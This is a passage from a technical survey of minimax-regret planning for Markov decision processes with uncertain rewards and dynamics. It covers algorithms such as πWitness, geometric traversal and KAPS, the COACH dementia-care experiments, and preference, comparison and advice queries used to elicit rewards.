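Regan and Boutilier prove two bounds for a planner that measures regret only against policies in Γ̃. The minimax regret it computes is too low by at most ε, and the policy it chooses has a true max regret at most 2ε above the smallest achievable.

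In the earlier example, with all three nondominated options on the list, the minimax-regret agent chooses A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, for a max regret of 1.6. Now suppose the list omits C. At x = 10 the best listed option is B, which returns 9, while C would return 10, so ε is 1. The planner therefore underestimates regret at x = 10 by 1. It chooses A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, and reports a max regret of 1.2, which is 0.4 below the true minimax regret of 1.6. The policy's true max regret is 2.2, which is 0.6 above the minimax.

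The limit of 2ε can be tightened to ε. Leaving out rivals can only lower a policy's apparent max regret, and by at most ε. The chosen policy's apparent max regret is at most the true minimax regret, so its true max regret exceeds the minimax regret by at most ε. Adding ε to the reported figure also gives an upper bound on the policy's true max regret. In the example, this bound is 1.2 + 1 = 2.2, which equals the policy's true max regret.

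The choice of policies for the short list matters a great deal. Because πWitness can stop at any time, Regan and Boutilier changed the order in which it checks policies, so that it starts with those that brought the greatest improvement when they were added. In the example, C improved the best listed value by 4 at its witness and B by only 1, so the algorithm would check changes to C first. In informal tests, this order reduced ε much faster than checking policies in the order they were found.

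They tested the short lists on random MDPs with six reward parameters, 30 with 128 states and 30 with 256. With 256 states, the minimax regret computed from a list of 500 policies was within 2% of the exact value on average. With 128 states, 300 policies were enough. Building the list of 500 took just under two hours, but each regret calculation with it took less than 0.4 seconds. The list is built before the user arrives, so the user only has to wait for the regret calculation after each answer.

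This speed would make it practical to choose questions by calculating the regret that would remain after each possible answer. Six parameters give six midpoint questions and twelve possible answers, so one round of calculations would take about five seconds, compared with an hour and a half for the server problem.

The 2% figure is the error in the computed minimax regret, not the extra regret of the chosen policy. Regan and Boutilier could measure it only because they had calculated the exact answer. πWitness doesn't calculate ε as it runs, so someone who stops it after 500 policies on a new problem has no guarantee of how good the list is.

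### Crossing from one region to the next

Eunsoo Oh and Kee-Eung Kim's *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* builds the full list much faster. A policy is optimal if no change of action in any state would improve it. For each possible change, this condition is a linear inequality in the rewards, so the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal form a region with flat sides. Together, the regions fill the reward set. In the four-option example, they are the intervals from 0 to 4, from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 10.

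The algorithm starts at any reward function, finds the optimal policy, and computes the walls of its region. It then tries to cross each wall by solving a linear program that reverses the inequality for that wall and keeps the others. If the program has a solution, the algorithm solves the ordinary MDP with that solution as the reward function. If the resulting policy is new, the algorithm adds it to the list and later crosses the walls of its region. Since the regions are connected, the algorithm eventually visits them all.

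πWitness slows down as its list grows, because each of its linear programs compares a candidate policy with every policy found so far. Geometric traversal only has to check whether a policy is already on the list, which takes the same time however long the list is. Its total running time is therefore linear in the number of nondominated policies. On random MDPs, Oh and Kim typically found it several orders of magnitude faster than πWitness. They also found that, with either algorithm, building the list took most of the time needed to compute a minimax-regret policy.

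Linear growth doesn't help much if the list of nondominated policies is enormous. An MDP with 64 states and 5 actions has 5⁶⁴ deterministic policies, and all of them could be nondominated. Oh and Kim therefore give an approximate version that draws a random line through the reward set and collects the policy for each region the line crosses. It finds where the line passes from one region to the next by solving simple equations instead of linear programs, then draws another line.

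The largest problems in the test had 64 states, four reward parameters and an average of 10,697 nondominated policies. The approximate method brought the error in minimax regret below 10% in 19 seconds, compared with 147 seconds for πWitness. It brought the error below 1% in 33 seconds, while πWitness did not reach that level within the 20-minute limit.

However, it needed about ten times as many policies to get the error below 10%, 575 compared with 56, because random lines find policies quickly but do not favour the ones that reduce the error most. The longer list would make little difference to a planner that uses it once. It would slow down a planner that goes through the list after every answer from a user, since the time for each regret calculation grows in proportion to the number of policies.

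These problems have far more nondominated policies than Regan and Boutilier's problems of the same nominal dimension, which averaged 10 for four parameters. The most likely explanation is that Oh and Kim count one dimension for each feature, while Regan and Boutilier count two. Regan and Boutilier's MDPs with four features averaged 6,116 nondominated policies, which is much closer to 10,697.

### Adding policies where the error is largest

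In 2011 Regan and Boutilier introduced the nondominated region vertex algorithm, which does calculate ε. It adapts a method that Hsien-Te Cheng developed for POMDPs in 1988.

Given a partial list, the algorithm divides the reward set into regions according to which listed policy is best. Within each region, Ṽ is linear because it is the value of a single policy. V* is convex, so the error V* − Ṽ is also convex and reaches its maximum at one of the region's vertices. The algorithm solves an ordinary MDP at each vertex and adds the optimal policy for the vertex with the largest error to the list. It stops when no vertex has an error above a chosen threshold, so ε is at most that threshold.

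Suppose the algorithm starts with A in the four-option example. The only region is the whole interval from 0 to 10. The error is 0 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 10, so the algorithm adds C. A is now the best listed option up to x = 6, and C is best above that. At x = 6 both return 6 while B returns 7, so the error is 1. If that is acceptable, the algorithm can stop with two policies. Otherwise it adds B, and the error falls to zero.

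Regan and Boutilier tested the algorithm on random MDPs with 128 states and six or eight reward parameters. It was faster than πWitness on small problems, but its speed advantage shrank as the reward dimension increased, probably because regions in more dimensions have many more vertices. Its main advantage was the error bound ε, which fell to well below 1% of its initial value after 500 policies and close to 0.1% after 2,000.

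They also point out a connection with planning for several agents. Suppose two robots work in separate rooms, and neither can affect the other's surroundings, but they share a reward that depends on what both do. For each robot, the other's policy determines the rewards. Finding the policies that are best for at least one policy the other robot might follow is much the same problem as finding the nondominated policies of an IRMDP, and researchers had already developed similar methods for it.

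### Changing the list while the user answers

Every answer from a user shrinks the reward set, and some listed policies are then no longer optimal for any remaining reward. For example, if the user confirms that x is at least 5, A can no longer be optimal. Removing such a policy speeds up later calculations and makes room for another. A short list can therefore become more accurate during questioning without getting longer.

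To decide whether to remove a policy, the planner solves a linear program that checks whether any remaining reward function makes that policy at least as good as every other policy on the list. It can often skip this step because the region vertex algorithm stores the reward function that led it to add each policy. If that reward function is still consistent with the user's answers, the policy stays. The algorithm then runs on the smaller reward set to find new policies. This can happen in the background, because an older list still gives valid results, although with a larger error. The planner stops asking questions once the computed minimax regret plus ε is below the level the user will accept.

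The 2011 dementia-care test, which used a version of the COACH system, compared this procedure with a fixed list. The task had 14 steps. At any moment the system could wait, give one of five increasingly intrusive prompts, or call a caregiver. More intrusive prompts were more likely to get the person to the next step, but the chance fell if the person had already been delayed or an earlier prompt had failed. The model had 3,012 state-action pairs but only 12 reward parameters.

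Regan and Boutilier limited the list so that each regret calculation took at most one second. This left room for less than 5% of the nondominated policies. They then allowed ten seconds of updating while the user thought about each question.

| | List updated during questioning | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to reach 20% of the initial bound | About 12 | Almost 35 |
| Final result | Optimal policy after about 60 questions | Stalled near 18% after about 40 questions |

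Both lists started with the same policies, so the difference in results came from updating. The percentages are upper bounds on max regret and include ε. The policy from the fixed list may have been closer to optimal than its 18% bound, but the planner could not prove this, even after more questions. With 12 parameters, listing vertices instead would have required solving 4,096 ordinary MDPs at the start and about 2,000 more after every answer that tightened a bound.

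### Rewards that add up

These methods become practical when a few parameters determine many rewards. In COACH, the reward is a sum of four terms, each of which depends on only one aspect of the situation. Learning the penalty for a particular prompt therefore determines that part of the reward in every state.

In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2011) developed ways to choose questions about rewards with this additive structure, and exact and approximate algorithms for robust planning with such rewards. They tested their methods on problems involving computing resources and assistive technology.

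Additive models save a great deal of questioning. Boutilier (2014), in *CSC2534 Lecture3*, illustrates them with cars that vary in colour, body style and engine power. Each feature has a scale from 0 for its worst level to 1 for its best, and a weight for how much the feature matters:

Utility = 0.2 × colour + 0.3 × body + 0.5 × power

A red two-door car with 280 horsepower scores 1 for colour, 1 for body and 0.7 for power, so its utility is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.85. With three colours, four body styles and three engines, there are 36 possible cars. The scales fix the values of the best and worst level of each feature, which leaves four levels to be valued. The three weights add up to 1, so two of them determine the third, and six numbers are enough to calculate the utility of all 36 cars.

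Additive structure also allows simpler questions. In a standard gamble about a whole car, the person must consider every feature at once, but with an additive model the gamble can involve a single feature. For instance, the person can compare a blue car with a lottery between a red one and a grey one, and ignore the engine and body because they are the same in every case. Such local questions reveal the relative values of one feature's options, but not how much that feature matters compared with the others. Measuring its importance requires a second type of question, in which several features change together.

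The two types of answer fit the reward sets that these algorithms can handle, although a weight multiplied by an unknown level would seem to make the problem nonlinear. The planner can avoid this by working with each level's contribution to the total. Suppose the person prefers blue for certain to a lottery that gives red with probability 0.6 and grey otherwise. Grey contributes nothing, so the answer means

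contribution of blue ≥ 0.6 × contribution of red

This is linear in the two contributions, even though the weight on colour is still unknown. But it links two parameters, so the reward set is no longer a box.

An additive model is correct only if the features do not interact. Boutilier's exact condition is that the person must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give each feature's levels the same probabilities. One lottery might offer an even chance of a red two-door car or a grey wagon, and another an even chance of a red wagon or a grey two-door car. Both give red half the time and a wagon half the time. Someone who likes red on a two-door car but hates it on a wagon will prefer the first lottery, and no additive utility can represent that preference. Similarly, if a loud prompt upsets a person more after a long delay, a COACH reward with separate terms for prompts and delays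 cannot represent that interaction. The true reward function then lies outside the reward set, so the minimax-regret guarantee does not hold.

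## 2013 to 2026: uncertain dynamics, dynamic programming and small sets of policies

The algorithms of 2009 to 2012 assume that the planner knows the dynamics exactly. From 2013, researchers also applied minimax regret to uncertain MDPs, in which the transition probabilities may be unknown as well as the rewards. Many of the properties that make unknown rewards manageable do not hold in these MDPs, so planners have had to rely on sampled models, approximate recursions and exhaustive search.

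### What uncertain dynamics change

In the notation of Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the value of a fixed policy depends on a matrix L, which holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state under that policy:

V = α·( r + γ L r + γ² L² r + … )

Here r lists the policy's expected reward in each state. The formula is linear in the rewards, but it contains every power of L, so it is not linear in the transition probabilities.

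*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with a discount factor of 1/2. An agent tries to reach a goal worth 2. Each attempt takes one step and fails with an unknown probability x. After a failure the agent can give up, which is worth 0, or use one step to go back and try again.

Value of giving up after one failure = 1 − x

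Value of trying until it succeeds = (1 − x) / (1 − x/4)

The agent that gives up therefore falls short by x(1 − x)/(4 − x). This loss is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, and peaks at about 0.07 near x = 0.54. With unknown rewards, regret is convex, so the adversary only has to check the vertices of the reward set. Here, checking only the ends of the interval would suggest that giving up causes no loss.

In the example, an agent that keeps trying makes 1/(1 − x/4) discounted attempts, which is 1 if x is 0 and 4/3 if x is 1. One policy therefore has a different vector of occupancy frequencies in each model. These vectors describe a single policy only if they give the same probability to each action in each state. That probability is f(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s, so the requirement is not linear, and the linear program for short lists of reward functions no longer works.

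Memory also becomes useful when the dynamics are unknown. An agent that has failed five times in a row has learned something about x, and the best policy may depend on what it has learned. By contrast, Xu showed that an agent with unknown rewards and known dynamics gains nothing by remembering its past.

### Sampling whole models

In 2013 Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues replaced the set of possible models with a finite set of samples (*Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*). Each sample is a complete MDP, with its own rewards and transition probabilities at every time step. In their disaster-rescue problem, for example, each sample is a map of the obstacles. Sampling whole maps preserves the dependencies between uncertain quantities, such as the shared effect of one obstacle on every route past it.

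The planner looks for one policy π that limits the regret in all the sampled models. With q as the label of a model, the program is:

Minimise δ subject to, for every q, s and a,

V*_q − Σ α(s) V_q(s) ≤ δ

V_q(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) Q_q(s, a)

Q_q(s, a) = r_q(s, a) + γ Σ P_q(t | s, a) V_q(t)

Each model has its own values, but all models share the policy π. The equation for V_q(s) makes the problem difficult because it multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown values. If the policy must be deterministic, each π(s, a) is 0 or 1, and a large constant can switch constraints on and off, as in Regan and Boutilier's program for the adversarial reward. This gives an exact mixed-integer program.

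For randomised policies, Ahmed and colleagues rewrite each product as a difference of two squares:

π × Q = [ (Q + π)/2 ]² − [ (Q − π)/2 ]²

They then approximate each square by straight lines between chosen points. If the squares at neighbouring points differ by ε, the approximation of one square is off by less than ε/4. Over a horizon of H steps with |A| actions, the resulting error in regret is at most

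|A| ε (1 − γ^(H−1)) / [ 4(1 − γ) ]

More points make ε smaller but the program larger.

The number of samples limits the size of problem that can be solved even more, so the choice of samples matters. Ahmed and colleagues generate many models and pick a few whose optimal policies differ as much as possible. On a 4 × 4 grid, they computed a policy from 15 models chosen this way. Its max regret over 250 models was within 10% of its max regret over the 15.

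They also use sample average approximation to estimate how far a policy is from optimal. The planner solves the problem for several small sets of models and averages the minimax regrets. This average estimates a lower bound, because a small set may omit the models that cause the most regret. The planner then tests one of the policies on a much larger set. The estimated gap is the policy's max regret on that set minus the average, and it was below 0.1 with 15 models. But the max regret over a sample can never exceed the max regret over the full set, and may be well below it if the worst model is rare. The estimate therefore cannot replace the guarantee that constraint generation gives for a fully specified reward set.

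### A cheaper measure of regret

The mixed-integer program is slow, so Ahmed and colleagues also minimise a substitute for regret, which they later named cumulative expected myopic regret (CEMR). Let R*(s) be the highest immediate reward available in state s. Then

CEMR(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) [ R*(s) − r(s, a) + γ Σ P(t | s, a) CEMR(t) ]

An action adds to CEMR only if another action in the same state would have given a higher immediate reward. Because R*(s) depends only on the rewards in s, CEMR is easy to calculate when uncertainties are independent across states and time steps. The planner can find the worst case for the last step, then work backwards one step at a time. Ahmed and colleagues reported that they could not exploit independence in this way for regret itself.

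CEMR does not account for where an action leads. *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three cells in a row. The agent starts in the first cell and has three time steps. Only the third cell has a reward, which is 1 in one model and 2 in the other. Staying in the first cell has a CEMR of 0, because no action there gives an immediate reward. Its max regret is 2, because the agent never reaches the reward.

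CEMR can also exceed regret. Suppose an agent can either accept a reward of −1 now to receive a reward of 10 at the next step, or do nothing. Accepting the −1 is optimal, so it has no regret, but its CEMR is 1. The 2013 paper stated that CEMR never exceeds regret. The 2017 paper drops this statement and gives separate bounds on how far CEMR can be above and below regret.

The later paper adds another method, which Ahmed and colleagues call minimising one-step regret. It improves a policy one time step at a time. When the planner changes the policy at step τ, it keeps the rest fixed. The earlier decisions determine how often the policy reaches each state at step τ, and the later decisions determine the expected value of each action there. The planner can compute both in advance for each model. The policy's value in each model is then linear in the action probabilities at step τ, so a small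 linear program can find the probabilities that minimise max regret. The planner works backwards through the steps and repeats until no single-step change lowers the max regret.

The method may stop too early if an improvement requires changes at two steps together. For example, entering a room may be worthwhile only if the agent also picks up what is inside. This caused little trouble in the tests, where starting from 500 random policies led to almost the same regret each time.

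The table gives results for the largest problems. In the inventory problem, a shop decides how much to order without knowing demand. Regret is the maximum over 250 test models.

| | One-step method | Randomised regret program | CEMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster rescue, 100 states: max regret | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.44 |
| Disaster rescue: time | 5.5 minutes | 1 hour (limit) | 1 hour (limit) |
| Inventory of up to 30 units: max regret | 1.76 | 2.01 | 1.87 |
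| Inventory: time | 2 minutes | 1 hour (limit) | 24 seconds |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that minimising the substitutes works better than minimising regret directly. For these large problems, the comparison mostly reflects the time limit, because the regret program had not finished. On the smallest grid, with nine states, it finished, and the one-step method still did slightly better on the test models, at 1.75 against 1.85. Both methods were given only 15 models, and the regret program for randomised policies is approximate.

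Minimising CEMR is fast for the inventory problem because uncertainty about demand is independent from one period to the next. In the disaster rescue problem the uncertainty is not independent, and minimising CEMR, too, requires a mixed-integer program.

### A Bellman equation for regret

Rigter and colleagues found a recursion that takes account of where an action leads. Their problems have no discounting and end when the agent reaches a goal. They work with costs, but the recursion is the same for rewards. Define the gap of an action as the value lost by taking it once and acting optimally from then on:

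gap(s, a) = V*(s) − r(s, a) − Σ P(t | s, a) V*(t)

A policy's regret from state s is V*(s) minus the policy's own value there. That value is the expected reward of its next action plus its value in the next state t, which equals V*(t) minus its regret from t. Substituting gives

Regret(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) [ gap(s, a) + Σ P(t | s, a) Regret(t) ]

Total regret is therefore the expected sum of the policy's gaps. In the example with three cells, an agent that stays put at the first step can no longer reach the third cell in time, so that step has a gap of 1 or 2, depending on the model, and later steps add nothing. CEMR differs from this sum only in comparing immediate rewards instead of long-term values.

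This equation is exact for a single known model. To choose a policy for several models, Rigter and colleagues let an adversary pick a model after each action. In every state, the planner takes the action that minimizes the worst-case sum of gap and future regret across the models. It repeats this calculation over all states until the values converge.

They state that this procedure exactly minimises max regret if uncertainties are independent, meaning that the parameters for one state-action pair do not restrict those for another. They argue that an adversary who picks a model separately for each pair gains nothing, since any combination of picks is itself one of the possible models.

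The argument omits the fact that V*(s) depends on the whole model, including the parameters of states the agent has not reached yet. Suppose a driver can go to a junction for free, take a toll road that costs either 3 or 30, or take a long way round that costs 6. From the junction, the driver can take a ferry that costs either 0 or 10, or a bridge that costs 5. The prices of the ferry and the toll road are independent.

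| Plan | Max regret | Figure from the recursion |
|---|---|---|
| Junction, then bridge | 5 | 7 |
| Junction, then ferry | 7 | 7 |
| Toll road | 30 | 30 |
| Long way round | 6 | 6 |

A driver who cannot randomise should go to the junction and take the bridge. The maximum regret is then 5, when the ferry is free. The recursion instead selects the long way round. When the driver sets off for the junction, the adversary sets the ferry's price to 10 and the toll to 3, so the toll road looks better by 2. At the junction, the adversary sets the ferry's price to 0, so the bridge looks worse by 5. The recursion adds these to get 7, although the ferry cannot have both prices at once.

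The recursion still gives a useful upper bound on a policy's max regret, because an adversary who may switch models can always choose not to. The bound is exact if no parameter affects the gaps at more than one step.

The adversary also sees each action before picking a model, so randomising does not help. In the act-or-stay example, the recursion gives a maximum regret of 1, not 10/11.

Engelen and colleagues later proved that minimising max regret over randomised policies is NP-hard even if the transition probabilities for different state-action pairs are independent. Their proof needs only uncertain actions that lead to one of two states, with nothing known about the probability of each.

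### Committing to several steps at a time

When uncertainties are dependent, Rigter and colleagues let the adversary change the model only every n steps. The agent picks an option, a plan for the next n steps that may depend on the state and on how many steps have passed. The adversary picks one model for all n steps, and then both choose again. Within each option, the planner solves a small minimax-regret problem with a mixed-integer program.

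In the example where the agent decides twice whether to act and x is between −10 and 10, the planner overestimates the max regret of acting once as 20 when n = 1. When n = 2, one option covers both decisions, and the planner finds the correct value of 10.

For any n, the computed figure is an upper bound on the policy's max regret. Doubling or tripling n can only lower the best bound the planner can find, or leave it the same. For n = 1, Rigter and colleagues also limit how far the bound can be from the truth:

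Error ≤ (δ_C + 2δ_V + 2δ_T C H) H

H is the largest expected number of steps to the goal, and C is the highest expected cost of any action. The other terms measure how much the models differ in an action's cost (δ_C), in the best achievable value from a state (δ_V) and in transition probabilities (δ_T). If only rewards are uncertain, δ_T is zero. The limit can be very loose. For the agent that acts once, it is (20 + 40) × 2 = 120, while the actual error is 10.

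Large values of n make planning slow. If each state can lead to k others, as many as kⁿ states may be reachable within one option, and the time to solve the mixed-integer program can grow exponentially with the number of reachable states. The total number of states has a much smaller effect, because the planner solves a separate program for each state.

The experiments used three problems with dependent uncertainties. The medical problem has 20 levels of health, seven days and three treatments, and patients differ in how they respond. Rigter and colleagues generated 250 versions of it, each with 15 sampled models. The disaster-rescue problem also used 15 models, with swamps and obstacles in different positions. In the third problem, an underwater glider crosses part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time between 6 am and 6 pm. Its 12 models are hourly forecasts of the currents on 1 May 2020.

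Options generally led to lower max regret than the other methods, and longer options did better than shorter ones. CEMR did poorly on all three problems when used one step at a time, and somewhat better when combined with options. The mixed-integer program for deterministic policies was the strongest competitor, but it did not finish the medical problem within the ten-minute limit. Although it solves its own problem exactly, its policies could depend only on the current state, so longer options beat it on the other two problems. Randomised options did better than deterministic ones of the same length, but they took so long to compute that longer deterministic options were the better choice.

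On 100 new models, the options still did well in the disaster rescue and medical problems. In the glider problem, the methods' results overlapped more.

### One reward function for every step

Uncertainty about a reward function is clearly dependent across steps and states, because the function stays the same throughout and a few parameters often determine rewards in many states. If the planner for the COACH dementia-care system used Rigter's recursion with short options, the adversary could make loud prompts harmful at one step and harmless a few steps later. The resulting regret bound would be valid but probably much too high, and the policy needlessly cautious.

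Dynamic programming has a similar limitation for worst-case value. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that dynamic programming works in general only if uncertainty is independent across states or across state-action pairs. The driver's example shows that for regret, even independence across state-action pairs is not enough.

When the dynamics are known, the recursion is unnecessary. Constraint generation chooses one reward function for the entire problem, so it handles recurring parameters exactly. The recursion and the sampling methods are for problems where the dynamics are uncertain too.

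### Preparing more than one policy

In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, published in August 2026, Lutz, Vos, Spaan and Lukina consider a planner that will learn the true model shortly before the agent starts. The planner could then compute the best policy for that model, but there may be no time to approve it or train people to carry it out. A rescue team, for example, can rehearse two or three plans before a disaster, but not one for every possible pattern of blocked roads. The planner therefore prepares k policies in advance and uses the best of them once it knows the model. The regret to minimise is

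max over models M of [ min over the k policies of their regret in M ]

With k = 1 this is ordinary minimax regret. Lutz and colleagues require each policy to be deterministic and to depend only on the current state. A policy with memory could use past observations to identify the model and switch plans, so it would behave like several policies while counting as one.

They prove that the problem is NP-hard even for k = 1, using 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables satisfies every clause, where each clause can be satisfied in up to three ways. In their construction, each variable becomes a state with two actions, "true" and "false", and each clause becomes a model. The agent visits the variables in order. In a given model, it earns 1 and stops as soon as one of its choices satisfies that model's clause. If none does, it earns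 nothing.

Take the formula (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or d). A policy that sets a to true and b to false satisfies the first clause at a and the second at b, so it earns 1 in both models. If we ignore discounting, the best policy for any single model earns 1, because one suitable choice is enough. A policy therefore has zero regret in every model exactly when its choices satisfy the whole formula. A fast method for finding the minimax regret would also solve 3-SAT.

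Randomising does not avoid this difficulty. A randomised policy with zero regret would have to satisfy every clause with certainty, so every assignment it might produce would be a solution. When the dynamics are known and the reward function is one of a list, randomising turns the problem into a linear program. In the 3-SAT construction, however, the dynamics vary between models, since the same choice ends the process in one and continues it in another.

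### How KAPS searches

Lutz and colleagues' algorithm, KAPS, runs one search inside another. Both searches use branch and bound, which splits the possible solutions into groups, calculates the lowest regret that any member of a group could have, and discards the group if that is no lower than the regret of the best solution found so far.

The outer search divides the models into k groups that each share a policy. It starts with models that conflict, meaning no single policy seems to do well in both. Adding a model to a group never lowers the group's minimax regret, so the search can rule out every division that puts two conflicting models together.

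The inner search finds the best policy for one group of models. At each stage it picks a state and an action and considers separately the policies that take the action there and those that do not. To get a lower bound, KAPS solves each model on its own with the actions still allowed and measures how far the result falls short of the model's unrestricted optimum. The largest shortfall is a valid bound because one shared policy cannot do better than a separate policy for each model.

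In the act-or-stay example with x equal to 10 or −1, acting has a max regret of 1. Any policy that stays has a regret of at least 10 when x is 10, so the search discards that branch. This saves no work when there is only one decision, but in a large MDP one such comparison can eliminate billions of policies. To find a good policy early, KAPS solves the average of the models. The search then splits first on the state that this policy visits most.

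### One policy, then two

Lutz and colleagues first tested KAPS with k = 1 on 13 problems, with a limit of five minutes each. KAPS had the lowest max regret on 11 of them, tying with the mixed-integer program on eight and clearly beating it on three. On the other two, the mixed-integer program was ahead by only 0.01. The difference was larger in proving that a policy was optimal, which KAPS did on nine problems and the mixed-integer program on three.

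On a taxi problem with 501 states, KAPS had a max regret of 12.5, compared with 21.3 for the mixed-integer program and CEMR, and 38.9 for Rigter's method with three-step options. CEMR's worst result came on a power-management problem, where its max regret was 31.5 and every other method's was 5.92. A simple method computes the best policy for each model and keeps the one with the lowest max regret. It matched the best result of any method on five of the 13 problems, in about a second or less.

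Going from one policy to two reduced regret the most on every benchmark. In the smallest version of Frozen Lake, an agent crosses slippery ice to earn a reward of 1, and there are seven possible layouts of the holes. The best single policy had a max regret of 1.00, so in at least one layout it lost almost the entire reward. Two policies eliminated all the regret, both here and in power management.

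The maintenance benchmark is the closest to an IRMDP, because its 18 models share the same dynamics and differ only in the cost of repairing or replacing a machine. KAPS found the best single policy for a version with 501 states in nine seconds and proved it optimal. With k = 2, it solved versions with up to 501 states, or up to 100 models, within about 100 seconds. An agent that could randomise would not need KAPS for the single-policy problem, since the linear program for a short list of reward functions would solve it.

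Engelen and colleagues also found that adding a second policy helped most. They tested sets of policies for controlling drones in uncertain wind and for cooling a data centre. In the data centre, the estimated max regret fell from 14.28 with one policy to 3.86 with two, and to 0.80 with ten. They chose the policies by clustering, so a better single policy may exist, and adding a second to it may reduce max regret by somewhat less.

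Extra policies reduce regret only if there is a way to tell which one to use. Lutz and colleagues assume that the true model is known before the agent starts. That is plausible for repair prices, which a manager can look up on the day. Engelen and colleagues instead let the agent try its policies repeatedly and increasingly favour those with the highest returns. With ten policies for the data centre, the agent had identified the best one in about half the runs after 10,000 rounds, although the policy it recommended by then was almost as good.

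Learning by trial requires the agent to see its rewards, which an agent in an IRMDP cannot do. A person would have to supply the missing information, but might not need to supply much. If the planner has prepared two policies with frequencies f and g, choosing between them requires knowing only whether r·f is greater than r·g, not the reward function r itself.

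## 2013 to 2026: asking for comparisons, advice and permission

A bound query asks a person whether one reward is at least a given number, which can be hard to judge. From 2013, researchers tried questions closer to everyday choices. A user might compare two collections of rewards, tell the agent what to do in a particular situation, or say whether a robot may walk on a carpet.

### Comparing bundles of rewards

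Weng and Zanuttini (2013), in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, assume someone can rank the possible rewards from worst to best but cannot put numbers on them. Shifting or rescaling all the rewards does not change which policy is best, so the planner can set the worst reward to 0 and the best to 1. It then has to find the values of the rewards in between.

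Their algorithm adapts value iteration, a standard planning method that starts by giving every state a value of 0. In each round, it adds the immediate reward for every action in every state to the discounted value of the states that may follow. The best action's total becomes the state's new value, and the rounds continue until the values settle. Without numerical rewards, these totals can't be calculated as numbers, so the interactive version uses a vector to record the expected number of each reward from an action. With three rewards r₁ < r₂ < r₃, one r₁ and one r₃ make the vector (1, 0, 1), and two r₂ make (0, 2, 0).

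To choose between two vectors v and w, the algorithm goes through up to three steps:

1. It checks the ranking. If, for every j, v has at least as many rewards of rank j or higher as w has, v is at least as good.
2. If the ranking doesn't settle the matter, a linear program finds the smallest possible value of r·v − r·w, given the ranking and all earlier answers. If this is not negative, v is at least as good. The algorithm also tries the reverse.
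3. If both tests fail, it asks a human tutor which bundle is better, and adds r·v ≥ r·w or the opposite inequality to the constraints.

The ranking cannot settle the choice between (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0), because the first bundle is worth 1 and the second is worth 2r₂. If the tutor prefers the first, r₂ is at most 1/2, and the algorithm can also rank two rewards of r₃ above four of r₂ without asking. A bound query could have established the same limit on r₂, but only by asking for a number or a choice between lotteries.

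Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Their method also avoids the NP-hard calculation of max regret, but without that figure, a tutor who stops early has no guarantee about the policy found so far. The bundles can also be hard to picture because their entries are expected, discounted counts. A real question might compare 3.7 of one reward with 1.2 of another and 2.9 of a third.

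### Asking later and asking less

The original algorithm makes a query whenever it cannot rank two actions, even if the answer turns out not to matter. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* (2015) modifies it to compute the vectors for all the actions in a state before making any query, because a third action may beat both of the two it could not rank. The modified algorithm then collects the open queries from all states and makes the most informative one first. The best selection method drew 5,000 reward functions at random from those still possible and picked the query that divided them most evenly.

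The last change allows small mistakes early on. In round t the algorithm drops an option if it could be better than another by at most e^(−t). This allowance is largest at first, when values are still rough, and shrinks towards zero, so the algorithm still converges to the optimal values.

The tests included the server problem with 90 states and the COACH dementia-care problem, both of which Regan and Boutilier had used. The table gives the average number of questions over 20 runs.

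| | Server problem | COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 188.7 | 169.9 |
| With delayed questions | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| With the most informative question first | 86.9 | 77.9 |
| With small early mistakes allowed | 66.3 | 71.2 |

Regan and Boutilier's bound queries had taken about 200 questions on the server problem and about 60 on COACH. The newer method starts with a complete ranking of the rewards, and its counts leave out any questions needed to obtain that ranking, so the comparison favors it.

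On random MDPs with 300 states, the three changes together reduced the number of questions from about 120 to about 40. The number of different rewards affected this count much more than the number of states. Waiting three rounds before asking anything reduced it further, to about 25 for an MDP with 50 states, but the number of vectors to keep can grow very rapidly. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy postpone all questions until they have approximated the full set of nondominated value vectors, and then ask the user for comparisons.

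A planner can also ask about whole policies. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, consider a robot that asks its operator to pick the best of k choices. They show that the robot loses nothing by offering only policies as choices. But people usually compare trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that a policy might produce, so the method also converts policy questions into trajectory questions.

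### Correcting the agent's plan

In *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018), the agent computes a minimax-regret policy and shows it to the user, who responds with advice. The agent then discards the reward functions that contradict the advice and computes a new policy. The method builds on the idea that a user may find it easier to correct a decision, such as a navigation device's route, than to compare bundles of rewards.

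In the simplest kind of advice, the user names an action that is at least as good as the one the agent chose. The user has to see the agent's choice but doesn't need to know the best action. In optimal action advice, the user names the best action in a state, which doesn't require knowing the agent's policy.

Benavent and Zanuttini add a kind that also gives the user's reason. In gain-risk successor advice, the user names an action a in state s and the next state t that makes it attractive. This is the state with the highest value of

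P(t | s, a) × [ V(t) − lowest value of any state ]

For a lottery with a 1/4 chance of 100 and a 1/2 chance of 10, with 0 as the lowest value, the scores are 25 and 5, so the player is hoping for the 100. If the larger prize were only 15, the scores would be 3.75 and 5, and the player would mainly hope for the 10. The player would buy a cheap enough ticket in both cases, so the purchase alone would not reveal which prize they were hoping for. Subtracting the lowest value ensures that adding the same amount to every reward does not change the answer.

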